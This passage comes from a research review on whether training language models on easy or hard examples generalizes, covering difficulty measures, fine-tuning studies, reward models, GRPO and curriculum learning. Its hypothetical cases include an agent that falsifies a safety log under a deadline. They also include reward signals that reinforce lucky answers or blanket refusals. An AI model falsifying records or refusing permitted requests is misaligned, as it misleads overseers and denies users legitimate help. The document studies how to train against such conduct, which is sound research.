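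More elaborate versions add more numbers for each question. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes two, one for how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones and one for how often a very weak model would get it right by luck. With four answer options and a guessing rate of 0.25, the 0.12 chance above becomes 0.34. Kordi and colleagues tried such versions and rejected them because they gave strange results. The most elaborate one placed questions that no model could answer in the middle of the difficulty scale, because the failures could be explained in other ways.

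The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results, and covered between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each dataset. The rankings barely changed when the researchers used only a quarter of the models. Two newer Qwen3 models from outside the collection also did worse as the questions got harder, so the ranking isn't specific to the models that produced it.

### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

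Kordi and colleagues compared their ranking with human measures such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Most of the correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. The strongest were 0.56 for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for reasoning steps in GSM8k. Neither measure matched the ranking well in the other datasets. The correlation was −0.08 for reasoning steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro, an enhanced version of MMLU. The researchers conclude that what makes a question hard for models differs from what makes it hard for people.

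This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because most of these measures don't record what people get wrong. A question's grade level reflects when schools teach the topic, and an eighth-grade question may be easy for most eighth-graders. The MATH questions also all came from the highest of that dataset's five difficulty levels, which removed most of the variation in difficulty that people would notice.

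Studies that use people's actual results find more agreement, though the amount varies a lot. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between human and model accuracy over 160 problems. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* found correlations of only 0.32 and 0.33 on two exams with more than 3,200 questions each. In *CREATE* (2026), a study of visual puzzles, people solved 26 puzzles that all eleven models missed, and models solved nine that no participant did.

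Some of the disagreement comes from the kind of answer a question has. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found that on Japanese quiz questions, models struggle more than people when the answer is a number or has no Wikipedia entry. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that questions that are easy for people are, on average, easy for models too, but that there is no level of difficulty at which large models stop making mistakes.

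Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, found more agreement between model-based estimates of difficulty and human judgments than Kordi's low correlations would suggest. They also estimated difficulty from leaderboard results, then asked people which of two questions was harder. The estimates matched the majority's choice for 94% of GSM8k pairs, 74% of ARC pairs and 73% of WinoGrande pairs, where guessing would give 50%. But according to Kordi and colleagues, Ding's group had selected the language models whose rankings best matched human judgments, which would raise the agreement. Many participants also said they couldn't easily rank the ARC and WinoGrande pairs.

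Asking a model to grade difficulty is no substitute for measuring it. GPT-4's rankings agreed with Ding's estimates for only about 60% of the ARC and WinoGrande pairs. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models don't reliably get better at judging what students find hard. Their ratings converge with one another but differ from the students' results. A developer who wants to sort ethical cases by how hard people find them should therefore ask people to rate the cases.

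Difficulty based on model errors has two further problems. The ranking goes out of date as models improve, and linear probes seem to recover it less well than they recover human difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes to estimate a question's difficulty. The probes' estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty on competition mathematics, but only 0.58 with model-based difficulty on GSM8k. The gap may partly reflect differences between the two sets of questions. Stronger evidence came from tracking one model through reinforcement learning. As it got better at mathematics, the probe for human difficulty improved and the one for model-based difficulty got worse.

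Models may also fail a question because the question is flawed. *From Small to Large* (2026) examined 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models got wrong. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the answer marked correct is to check the pulse. Kordi and colleagues looked for such errors in their hardest questions and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8k they found five wrong labels, less than 4% of the hardest tenth of questions, which is too few to explain their results.

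### Training on one tenth of the range

Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten equal bins, from bin 0 (easiest) to bin 9 (hardest). Besides ARC, GSM8k, MMLU-Pro and MATH, they used BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks chosen because models found them difficult, and MuSR, which asks about long stories such as murder mysteries. The seven models they tested, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had 1 to 14 billion parameters and were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already trained them to follow requests. The researchers fine-tuned each model on one bin at a time, tested it on the other nine, and compared the results with its zero-shot scores.

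Fine-tuning helped less as the gap in difficulty between the training and test bins grew, and some models eventually did worse than they had zero-shot. This happened whether the test bins were harder or easier than the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 14B did well on nearby easy bins after training on bin 0, but its results got worse quickly from bin 5 upward. On BBH, training on the hardest bins made it worse at easy questions.

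The results differed a good deal between datasets. On GSM8k, the Qwen models generalized moderately well, but the Llama models didn't improve on most bins. On ARC, fine-tuning changed almost nothing, whichever bin the researchers trained on or tested. Larger models scored higher overall, but their gains from fine-tuning generalized no better.

Fine-tuning can harm a model for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so a score below zero-shot is weaker evidence against training on easy data than it looks. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the MATH dataset's own solutions, every model did significantly worse than zero-shot. They got around this by substituting correct solutions written by Qwen and Llama models, so that each model trained on text that resembled its own. They mention no such substitution for the other datasets, where unfamiliar answer styles may also have lowered the scores. Style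 alone wouldn't explain why the harm grew with the difficulty gap, but it could explain why so many scores fell below zero-shot instead of just above it.

The amount of training data also varied widely. An MMLU-Pro bin has about 1,200 questions and a MuSR bin about 75. The researchers excluded two other datasets from their main results because training on bins of fewer than 55 questions produced no measurable learning, and MuSR's bins aren't much larger.

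Their advice to train on a range of difficulties is sensible, but their experiment doesn't test it because no model was trained on a mixture.

### Compared with a mixture

Ding and colleagues divided training questions into seven levels of difficulty, fine-tuned a model on each level, and compared it with a model trained on the same number of questions of randomly mixed difficulty. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo for GSM8k and problems from American mathematics competitions. For chess puzzles, they used a small GPT-2 model already trained on chess games.

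Training on a single difficulty level tended to help most on test questions of similar difficulty, as Kordi and colleagues later found too. On the two mathematics datasets, models trained on the harder levels generalized much worse than the model trained on the mixture. On chess, training on a single level helped across a wider range of difficulty. There was usually only one random set for comparison, so small differences mean little.

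The competition problems are especially informative because their difficulty is based on the percentage of students who solved each one. Even on this human scale, the benefit of training faded as the gap in difficulty between training and test problems grew, although Kordi and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found broad generalization because they relied on human ideas of difficulty.

### Solving the hard question and failing the easy one

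Under the Rasch model, all test-takers find the same questions hardest, so a language model that can solve a hard question should be very likely to solve an easier one. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* tests this with pairs of questions in which the harder one requires everything the easier one does, plus something more, so which question counts as harder doesn't depend on who gets it wrong. In one pair, the easy question asks how many bedrooms John has if he owns two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard question adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows.

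The consistency score is the chance that a model solves the easy question, given that it has solved the hard one:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\sum_i P(a_i)\,P(b_i)}{\sum_i P(b_i)}$$

Here $P(a_i)$ and $P(b_i)$ are the model's chances of solving the easy and hard question in pair $i$ on a single try. Suppose the model always solves the easy question in one pair and solves the hard one 90% of the time. In a second pair, it solves the easy question 50% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. The score is (0.90 + 0.05) / 1.0, or 95%. The first pair counts for more because the model solves its hard question more often.

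GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average consistency score, 92.2% across mathematics, coding and following instructions, and Llama-2-7b had 65.5%. GPT-4 Turbo's score should be compared with how often it solves easy questions in general. In coding, it solved 85.5% of all the easy questions, and its consistency score was 88.1%. Knowing that it had solved the harder version of a question therefore raises our estimate of its chance of solving the easy version by less than three percentage points.

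Many of GPT-4's failures look like slips, such as using information that the question didn't need or counting from day 1 instead of day 0. People make such mistakes too. The study assumes that people would score 100% apart from carelessness, but it didn't test any, so we can't tell how unusual GPT-4's inconsistency is. The result does show that success on hard cases doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. A developer who trains a model on moral dilemmas would still have to check how it handles plain requests.

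### Does this refute the earlier finding?

Kordi and colleagues write that their results challenge the claim that easy training data can recover performance on hard questions. But Hase and colleagues asked whether easy data does as well as hard data, while Kordi and colleagues mainly asked whether either kind improves an instruction-tuned model, so both can be right. For example, an instruction-tuned model might get 60% of the hardest questions right zero-shot, 60% after training on easy data and 61% after training on hard data. Easy data would then do almost as well as hard data without improving the model.

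ARC seems to be a real case of this. Kordi and colleagues correctly count it as an example of almost no generalization across difficulty levels. But training on hard ARC questions helped no more than training on easy ones, so using easy data instead sacrificed hardly any benefit.

The three studies of training differ in several other ways:

| | Hase and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
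|---|---|---|---|
| Source of difficulty | mostly human measures | human results or model errors | model errors |
| Main model before training | Llama-2-70b, without instruction training | GPT-3.5 Turbo, or GPT-2 trained on chess | Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned |
| Training | 8 to 10 examples in the prompt, or 160 questions | fine-tuning on one of seven levels | fine-tuning on one of ten bins |
| Comparison | hard data and no training | data of mixed difficulty | no training |

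Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. Llama-2-70b had only been pretrained, so almost any set of solved questions could show it that it was supposed to answer correctly. An instruction-tuned model has already learned this. If easy examples work mainly by eliciting abilities the model already has, they should help an instruction-tuned model much less, which is roughly what Kordi and colleagues found.

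The amount of training matters as well. Hase's QLoRA runs made only about a dozen updates. Kordi and colleagues changed all the weights and went through each bin five times, which comes to about 750 updates on MMLU-Pro at a batch size of eight. Training of that length can pull a model toward the kind of question it is seeing. Liu and colleagues, whose models got worse on hard arithmetic after fine-tuning on easy arithmetic, saw the same thing. Plain fine-tuning was also the one method that failed to carry over to larger problems in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*

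Kordi and colleagues put more weight on how the studies measure difficulty. They argue that a model can do well on a "hard" test set without generalizing very far if the set includes many questions that models find easy. This is a fair criticism of school grades and question lengths as measures of difficulty. But the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because Hase's group also used a measure based on the errors of smaller models, and they report that easy data remained nearly as good as hard data by that measure.

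The size of the gap between easy and hard questions may explain some of the rest. For that measure, Hase and colleagues compared the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30%, groups whose midpoints are 70 percentile points apart. The midpoints of Kordi's bins 0 and 9 are 90 points apart. Hase's results also got worse as the gap widened.

Kordi's experiment also cannot settle the matter because it lacks a score that Hase's ratio requires, that of a model both trained and tested on hard questions. Kordi and colleagues left out all cases where the training and test bins were the same, because the model would have been tested on its own training questions. The nearest substitute is the score from training on bin 8 and testing on bin 9. Holding back part of each bin for testing would have allowed a direct comparison, and repeating that comparison with base and instruction-tuned models would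 show how much the starting point matters.

So Hase's narrower claim still holds. A few easy examples can get a base model to use most of the knowledge that a few hard examples would. Kordi's results count against a broader conclusion people might draw, that developers can fine-tune a finished model on easy cases alone and expect it to improve on the hardest ones. The second premise of the challenge to hard-case training, that the finding holds however we measure difficulty, is in doubt. Hase's one model-based measure supports it, but in both other studies training helped most when the training examples were close in difficulty to the test.

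### What "hard" could mean for an ethical case

Every method in this section needs an answer key. Whether one is available for an ethical case depends on what makes the case hard.

A dying patient asks a nurse how long she has left, and her family has begged the nurse not to tell her. Thoughtful people who know all the facts may disagree about what the nurse should say. If we counted a model as wrong whenever it disagreed with a panel's verdict, the difficulty scores would depend on the panel. When twelve models agree on an answer that contradicts the key to a medical question, a doctor can check whether the key is wrong, but nobody could check the panel's verdict about the nurse in that way. For cases like this, how much people disagree would be a better measure of difficulty than how often models are "wrong".

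Other cases are hard because the moral problem is easy to miss. Someone asks an assistant to merge two mailing lists, and a note in one of the files says that the company promised those subscribers never to share their addresses. Almost anyone would see the problem once it was pointed out. Errors can measure this kind of difficulty, because we can record whether the model mentions the promise. But an exam question that asks whether it is acceptable to break the promise removes the difficulty, so training on such questions gives a model no practice in noticing moral problems.

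A case can also be hard to act on when the right answer is obvious, as with the engineer's safety log and its deadline. In principle, we could fit the Rasch model to conduct instead of answers, scoring 1 when a model leaves the log alone and 0 when it falsifies the log. A tighter deadline could then raise the scenario's measured difficulty without making the moral question harder. A developer who ranked training scenarios by how often models answer the moral question wrongly in a quiz would rank this one among the easiest.

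## Reward models and reinforcement learning at different difficulties

In most of the studies so far, a model learned to imitate correct answers that people had written. Developers often can't shape a model's conduct this way, because nobody has written the ideal response to every situation an agent will meet. They use reinforcement learning instead, often with a reward model to score the attempts. If people can reliably judge only easy cases, the reward model has to learn from those and then score attempts at hard ones. The challenge to hard-case training assumes, in its third premise, that this works.

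In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of generalization on the competition problems in the MATH dataset. They supplied worked solutions for the easy problems (levels 1 to 3) but only the questions for the hard ones (levels 4 and 5). They expected a model that judges solutions to generalize further than one that writes them, because judging is usually easier.

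### A judge that learned from easy problems

The solvers were versions of Llemma, an open model with extra pretraining on mathematics. They were fine-tuned on solutions to easy problems. The judges were reward models of two main kinds. An outcome reward model learns from whole solutions, each marked right or wrong by its final answer. A process reward model learns from marks on each step, so it can penalise a solution in which two mistakes cancel out.

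Suppose a process reward model assigns the steps of a four-step solution probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 of being correct. Sun and colleagues turned such a list into a single score by taking either the lowest value, here 0.3, or the product, about 0.19. With either method, one low-rated step gives the whole solution a low score.

The simplest use of a judge is re-ranking, which leaves the solver unchanged. The solver writes many solutions to a problem, and the judge scores each one. Best-of-n keeps the solution with the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of the solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If three solutions reach 12 with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and two reach 15 with scores of 0.7 and 0.6, a majority vote picks 12 but weighted voting picks 15.

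Weighted voting with a judge trained only on easy problems beat plain majority voting, by a larger margin on hard problems than on easy ones. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter solver and judge got 52.5% of a 500-problem test right. Best-of-n did worse, and Sun and colleagues suspect this is because it over-optimizes the score. Among many attempts, the one with the highest score may be the one whose score is most wrong.

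Outcome reward models also generalized surprisingly well, given that they had learned only from final answers. Sun and colleagues found that the outcome model's predictions matched the process model's predictions more closely than they matched the final-answer labels it had trained on. The outcome model had apparently learned to check steps, which would explain why such models can evaluate solutions to hard problems, since these solutions often have more steps but each step is not much harder to check.

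Whether a model that judges moral cases would generalize like this depends on what makes the case hard. It is easier to see that falsifying a safety log to meet a deadline is wrong than to resist doing it, so a model trained on plain cases of dishonesty would probably still recognise it. But judging what the nurse told her dying patient is about as hard as deciding what to say, and her answer has no separate steps for the model to check.

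### Gains on easy problems and gains on hard ones

Sun and colleagues next used the judge as the reward in reinforcement learning, mainly with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In each round, the solver writes solutions to a batch of problems, and each solution gets a reward from the judge, from a program that checks final answers, or from both. Another network, the value model, predicts at each point in a solution how much reward the solver would normally get. Training makes the words that led to a reward more likely if the reward was higher than predicted, and less likely if it was lower. A penalty keeps the solver from drifting too far from where it started.

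The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter solver, which was first fine-tuned on the easy part of PRM800K. This dataset contains solutions by a version of GPT-4 in which people marked the individual steps.

| Reinforcement learning | Easy test problems | Hard test problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| easy problems, checking answers | 42.0% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
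| hard problems, checking answers | 34.0% | 9.2% | 21.0% |
| all problems, checking answers | 42.0% | 10.7% | 25.6% |
| all problems, with the easy-trained judge and answers to easy problems only | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |

Sun and colleagues recommend the method in the last row, which raised the overall score by nearly half. Most of that gain came from easy problems. The percentages imply that about 260 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the solver got about 41 more easy problems right and only 7 more hard ones. When the same method started from higher-quality worked solutions written by ChatGPT, it raised accuracy from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems and from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones, a gain of about three hard problems.

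It is also unclear how much the judge contributed to those few, because the recommended run added both the judge and the hard questions to the run on easy problems. With Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an algorithm that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, adding the hard questions lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%, even though the judge was scoring the attempts. Every run also used hard answers in a small way, since the researchers chose when to stop training by testing on problems from all five levels.

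The row for hard problems alone bears most directly on the deliberate-practice intuition. Practice on hard problems, with correct answers to check against, made the solver worse at hard problems than before, while practice on easy ones made it slightly better.

Plain fine-tuning did not have this effect. The solver got 12.2% of the hard test problems right after copying worked solutions to easy problems and 13.0% after copying solutions to hard ones, a difference of two problems. Hase and colleagues found a similar result for easy and hard data. A worked solution can show the model a method it could never have found itself. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a correct solution on its own before training can reinforce it, and this solver rarely did so on level 4 and 5 problems.

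### Programming problems

Sun and colleagues repeated the re-ranking experiment on APPS, a set of programming problems at introductory, interview and competition levels. They trained both the solver and an outcome reward model only on introductory problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test.

When the judge chose among 16 programs instead of accepting a single one, the 34-billion-parameter solver's accuracy rose from 21% to 30% on introductory problems, from 3.3% to 10.7% on interview problems, and from 0% to 3% on competition problems. There were 100 competition problems, so the last gain is three more problems solved.

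The interview result is the strongest evidence here that a judge can generalize to harder problems. But a judge can only choose among the programs the solver has written. In a separate count, at least one of the solver's 16 attempts was correct for only 18.3% of the interview problems, so even a perfect judge would have failed on more than four in five.

### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

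Much of the later research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the value model. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages that answer. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the two correct ones.

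If all eight answers are correct, the mean is 1 and every answer equals it, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. *BV-Blend* (2026) includes a short proof that this holds whenever all the rewards in a group are equal. (In practice, a small constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero.)

*VeriGate* (2026) gives the chance of such a tie as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that a single answer is correct and $G$ is the size of the group. With eight answers, the chance of a tie is 0.8% when the model solves the problem half the time, 10% when its success rate is 25%, 66% when it is 5%, and 92% when it is 1%.

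The formula is symmetrical, so a problem that the model solves 95% of the time also produces ties 66% of the time. Under GRPO, the model learns most often from problems it solves only some of the time, and nothing built into the method favors hard problems over easy ones. However, training usually raises success rates, which moves easy problems towards certain success and hard ones towards the middle of the range.

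### Training on the hardest tenth

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which problems a developer should choose for GRPO if it can afford only a tenth of them. They had each model try every problem in the GSM8K training set five times and ranked the problems by how often the model solved them. They then trained separate copies of the model on the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth, a tenth from the middle, or a random tenth, with the same number of updates for each.

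The abstract reports gains of up to 47% from the hardest tenth, against 3–15% from the easiest. The largest gain in the main results is actually 39.4 points, and the lower range describes three models on GSM8K. A fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, behaved quite differently. These are the gains on the GSM8K test, in percentage points:

| Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
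| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

A random tenth of the problems did nearly as well as the hardest tenth, trailing by one to five points. So for the first three models, avoiding the very easiest problems mattered most. On a second task, keeping track of objects as people swap them, the hardest tenth had a clearer advantage over a random tenth for the two Qwen models. But that task had only 125 training problems, so each tenth was about a dozen.

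Pikus and colleagues explain the pattern by counting how many updates came from groups with mixed results. When Qwen3-4B trained on its easiest GSM8K problems, only 3.7% of groups were mixed, compared with 34.1% for its hardest. Llama started weaker and made mistakes even on its "easy" problems, so 20.9% of those groups were mixed, and it learned a lot from them. Across models and tasks, the share of mixed groups accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how much the models improved.

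In another experiment, Qwen3-4B reached 84% after training only on problems it had previously solved less than a quarter of the time. It reached 68% after training on the same number of problems that it had solved more often, and 77% after training on all of them together. Adding the easier problems to the hard ones lowered the score because the number of updates was fixed, and many updates used problems that the model already got right every time.

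### Deliberate practice, or a property of the algorithm?

These results resemble Ericsson's account of expertise, in which people stop improving if they only repeat what they can already do. Even if practising at the edge of their ability helps people, there are two reasons to doubt that the results support the same intuition about training AI on hard cases.

The GSM8K test covers the full range of grade-school problems. If training on hard problems raises a model's score on it, that shows hard practice helps in general, but not that hard cases require it. Pikus and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on a much harder competition exam, AIME 2025. With eight attempts per question, the original model and the one trained on easy problems each solved five of the 15 questions (33.3%), and the one trained on hard problems solved just one more (40.0%).

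Second, hard problems lose most of their advantage when the feedback takes another form. In on-policy distillation, the teacher model rates each word of the student's answer by whether the teacher would have been more or less likely than the student to write it. This doesn't involve comparing the student's answers with one another, so a correct answer gets as much feedback as a wrong one.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* varied the difficulty of the practice problems under this method. In one comparison, a student trained either only on problems it had solved in all four attempts or only on problems it had failed in all four. It averaged 41.4% on six mathematics tests either way, the same as with no selection. A larger student averaged 52.2% when trained on the solved problems and 52.1% when trained on the failed ones. Scores hardly differed even on the hardest of the six tests, where the smaller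 student scored 4.0% and 4.4% and the larger one 8.0% and 7.8%.

The student models trained only on grade-school problems and those trained only on extremely hard ones finished within two points of each other, and both groups got more than 80% of the improvement from the broad mixture. Dropping only the problems that the student already solved reliably added about another half a point.

These results suggest that GRPO needs hard practice problems mostly because of how it extracts information from attempts. If the feedback on an attempt is rich enough, an easy problem is nearly as useful as a hard one. But distillation needs a teacher that already has the skill, so a developer could use it to pass on good conduct from one model to another, but not to produce the first model that behaves well.

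### When hard problems reward the wrong thing

Sun and colleagues found that training on hard problems hurt performance, while Pikus and colleagues found that it helped the most. Much of this conflict is probably explained by how often the models could solve the hard problems. In the Pikus study, Qwen3-4B could still solve some of the hardest grade-school problems, and a third of its groups of attempts contained both right and wrong answers. In the Sun study, Llemma solved about one in eight of the hard competition problems. The studies also used different algorithms, but neither algorithm can reinforce correct solutions if the model never produces any.

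*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found the same thing within a single setup. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer. The study used GRPO to train two math versions of Qwen2.5 on problems the models solved easily, sometimes, or never in eight attempts. The middle group gave the largest gains and the unsolved group the smallest. Adding the hardest problems to the easy and medium ones made the results worse.

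To find out why, the researchers trained a model on one problem at a time. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved its accuracy on other problems. The effects of hard problems varied widely, and some reduced its accuracy well below the starting level. In one case, the model had answered a geometry problem by writing "40" with no reasoning. The answer happened to be correct, so it earned the full reward, and training made the model more likely to skip the reasoning.

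GRPO's formula makes such accidents worse because it reinforces correct answers more strongly when they are rarer, whether they came from insight or luck. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each correct answer when there are two. When the model has almost no idea how to solve a problem, a correct answer is more likely to come from luck.

A moral case could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model handles a subtle request for medical information badly in seven of eight attempts and flatly refuses in the other, and the scoring program accepts refusals. Training would then strongly reinforce refusing, even if the model had not noticed what made the request delicate.

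In the one-problem experiments, every run scored zero on the hardest group of test problems, whether the training problem was easy, medium or hard. The researchers therefore left that group out of their comparison.

### Moving from easy to hard during training

If hard problems are useless at first but become useful as the model improves, it seems sensible to start with easy problems and gradually make them harder. This is called curriculum learning. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes it as an indirect form of exploration, because it gives the model problems where it has some chance of finding a reward. One method it covers makes a hard problem easier by starting the model near the end of a worked solution, then moving the starting point back towards the beginning. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model learns from a few easy problems with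 answers, then trains itself on progressively harder problems without answers.

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested how hard training problems should be. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with GRPO and re-measured the difficulty of the problems as it learned. One version always used problems that the model got right in three to five of eight attempts. Another began with easier problems and moved to harder ones whenever progress stalled. Averaged over three runs, the first reached 64.5% accuracy. The second reached 65.9% while training on problems it got right in two to four of eight attempts, then fell to 64.1% after moving on to those it got right in one to three.

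The pattern held in all three runs, but the differences are under two points, on one small model and one set of problems. The more useful finding may be that difficulty changes quickly during training. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 problems through an ordinary training run. Only 21% of those that started at medium difficulty ended there, although the overall ranking from easy to hard stayed fairly stable. A developer who sorted ethical scenarios by difficulty only once, before training, would soon have an outdated list.

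In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found that no way of ordering training problems by difficulty was consistently better than random order, either in fine-tuning or in reinforcement learning. They generated artificial word problems and logic puzzles whose difficulty depends on the number of reasoning steps, premises or characters involved. They then trained models on the lower difficulty levels from easy to hard, from hard to easy, in shifting mixtures, or in random order, always with the same number of updates.

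The paper's results on harder problems matter more here than its result about ordering. All the test problems in the main comparison were harder than any in training, and reinforcement learning greatly improved the models' accuracy on them. Training Llama-3.2-3B on word problems that require adding up 2 to 10 quantities raised its accuracy from 15% to 94% on problems with 11 quantities, and from 10% to 87% on problems with 16 or more. Training it on chains of 1 to 5 deductions raised its accuracy on chains of 11 or more from 44% to 87%. The researchers generated the problems themselves, so memorised answers are a much less likely explanation for these gains than they would be for gains on public exam questions.

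This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning on easy problems can be enough, though the harder problems only required repeating the same operation more times. Results also varied by model, and Llama-3.2-1B reached only 27% on the longest chains, up from 3%. The training method mattered too, as it had in the planning study described earlier. Fine-tuning on worked solutions sometimes made models worse at the harder problems. Mordig and colleagues did not train any model on the harder levels, so their results can't show how much more hard training would have added.

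Competition problems at levels 4 and 5 are harder in a different way, since they often require an idea that easier problems never use. That may be why Sun's solver gained so little on them. Ethical cases could be harder in either way. A long task that involves keeping five promises instead of one resembles the longer word problems, while weighing a promise against someone's safety introduces a conflict that cases about promises alone do not contain.

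### The same problem in a different form

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, the planning study in which training on small problems helped with larger ones, mainly investigated whether models generalize when a problem's form changes, rather than its difficulty. The goal in each problem is to find the shortest time needed to finish a task when some steps can happen at once and others must wait. The researchers wrote each problem in three forms that require the same calculation: an everyday English description, a graph listing which steps come before which, and computer code.

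Training on one form usually produced high scores on that form but little reliable improvement on the others. After GRPO training on graphs alone, a small Qwen model could work through a graph but didn't recognise the same structure in English. One question described a first fishing trip in which buying a rod and buying bait could happen at the same time. The model added up all the steps and answered 85 minutes instead of the correct 80.

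Training on graphs first and English afterwards worked much better. With 40 updates on each, the model got 78.2% of the English problems right, against 69.8% after 80 updates on English alone. In the reverse order it got 43.1%. So the order of training can matter a lot when the form of the problem changes, even though it made no consistent difference for Mordig's models. But the reverse order may have scored lower because it ended on graphs, which pulled the model away from the form used in the test. Graph training helped with the English problems only when training in English followed it.

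A change of setting may be a bigger obstacle to good conduct than a change in difficulty. A developer might train a model on written questions about honesty, from easy to very hard, and then deploy it as an agent that edits files. The planning results suggest that a few easy cases in the agent's own setting could help more than many hard quiz questions.

### Plain cases that leave nothing to correct

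Because GRPO depends on groups with mixed results, it is inefficient for training conduct in scenarios where the agent almost never misbehaves. Suppose a developer trains an agent on the safety-log scenario, with a reward of 1 for leaving the log alone and 0 for falsifying it. With no deadline, the agent might falsify the log once in a thousand attempts. In groups of eight attempts, only about one group in 125 would then contain a failure, and the agent would learn nothing from the rest. If a tight deadline makes it falsify the log a quarter of the time, about nine groups in ten would be mixed.

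This reason for including harder cases doesn't rely on any comparison with people. An algorithm that learns from the difference between good and bad attempts can only correct bad conduct that occurs in training. The cases therefore have to be ones in which this particular model sometimes behaves badly, though a person might find the right course obvious in all of them. They also mustn't be so hard that the model always fails. If all eight attempts falsify the log, the algorithm again has no difference to learn from.

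Replacing the 0 and 1 with a reward model's graded scores would avoid most ties, but GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so the size of the differences between them hardly matters. If seven honest answers score 0.90 and an eighth scores 0.91, the eighth gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as if it had been the only honest answer. Where the model already behaves well every time, a gap of 0.01 is probably a scoring error, and training would reinforce whatever caused it.

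## Theory: when easy examples can be enough

Elicitation is the usual explanation for why third-grade questions help a model with college science. The model learned the science in pretraining, but it also learned to continue text in many other ways, including the way a confused student would. A few solved questions show it that the task is to answer science questions correctly. Their difficulty should then matter little, because they only indicate the task and don't teach the subject.

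### What elicitation predicts

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use simple models to show how eliciting an ability differs from teaching a new one. Suppose a learner starts with 1,024 possible rules that it treats as equally likely. It needs 10 bits of information to settle on one, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If it sees an example whose answer only one of the rules predicted, it can discard the other 1,023 at once. Donoway and colleagues call this hypothesis collapse. In their example, a model could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One solved example may be enough to show which kind of answer the user wants.

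A single yes-or-no label can narrow many candidate rules down to a few only if the learner thought that label very unlikely. On average, such a label provides at most one bit of information, so picking out one of 1,024 rules takes at least ten labels. A full written answer can provide much more information. A developer who has only a few plain ethical cases should therefore write good responses to them instead of just marking responses as acceptable or unacceptable.

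Teaching is slower because the examples must cover every concept the model lacks. If a task involves 20 such concepts and each example covers one at random, the model needs about 72 examples on average to see them all. Until then, it keeps failing on the concepts it hasn't seen.

If the elicitation account is right, gains should come from the first few examples and then level off, and easy examples should work about as well as hard ones. Neither kind should help much if the model already answers questions properly, or if pretraining left out the subject.

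The account would be less plausible if the advantage of hard examples kept growing as more were added, in a subject the model was known to have mastered, or if easy examples produced large gains in a skill the model could not have acquired beforehand. Some existing results already fit the account poorly. If examples work by indicating the task, their school grade should matter little, but third-grade questions recovered much less of the gain than high-school ones. Kordi and colleagues also found that training helped most at nearby levels of difficulty, which elicitation alone doesn't predict.

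The account can become circular, because we can call any success elicitation and blame any failure on missing knowledge. To avoid this, we need a separate measure of what the model knew before training. Zero-shot scores aren't enough because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, a hidden ability and an absent one can produce the same score.

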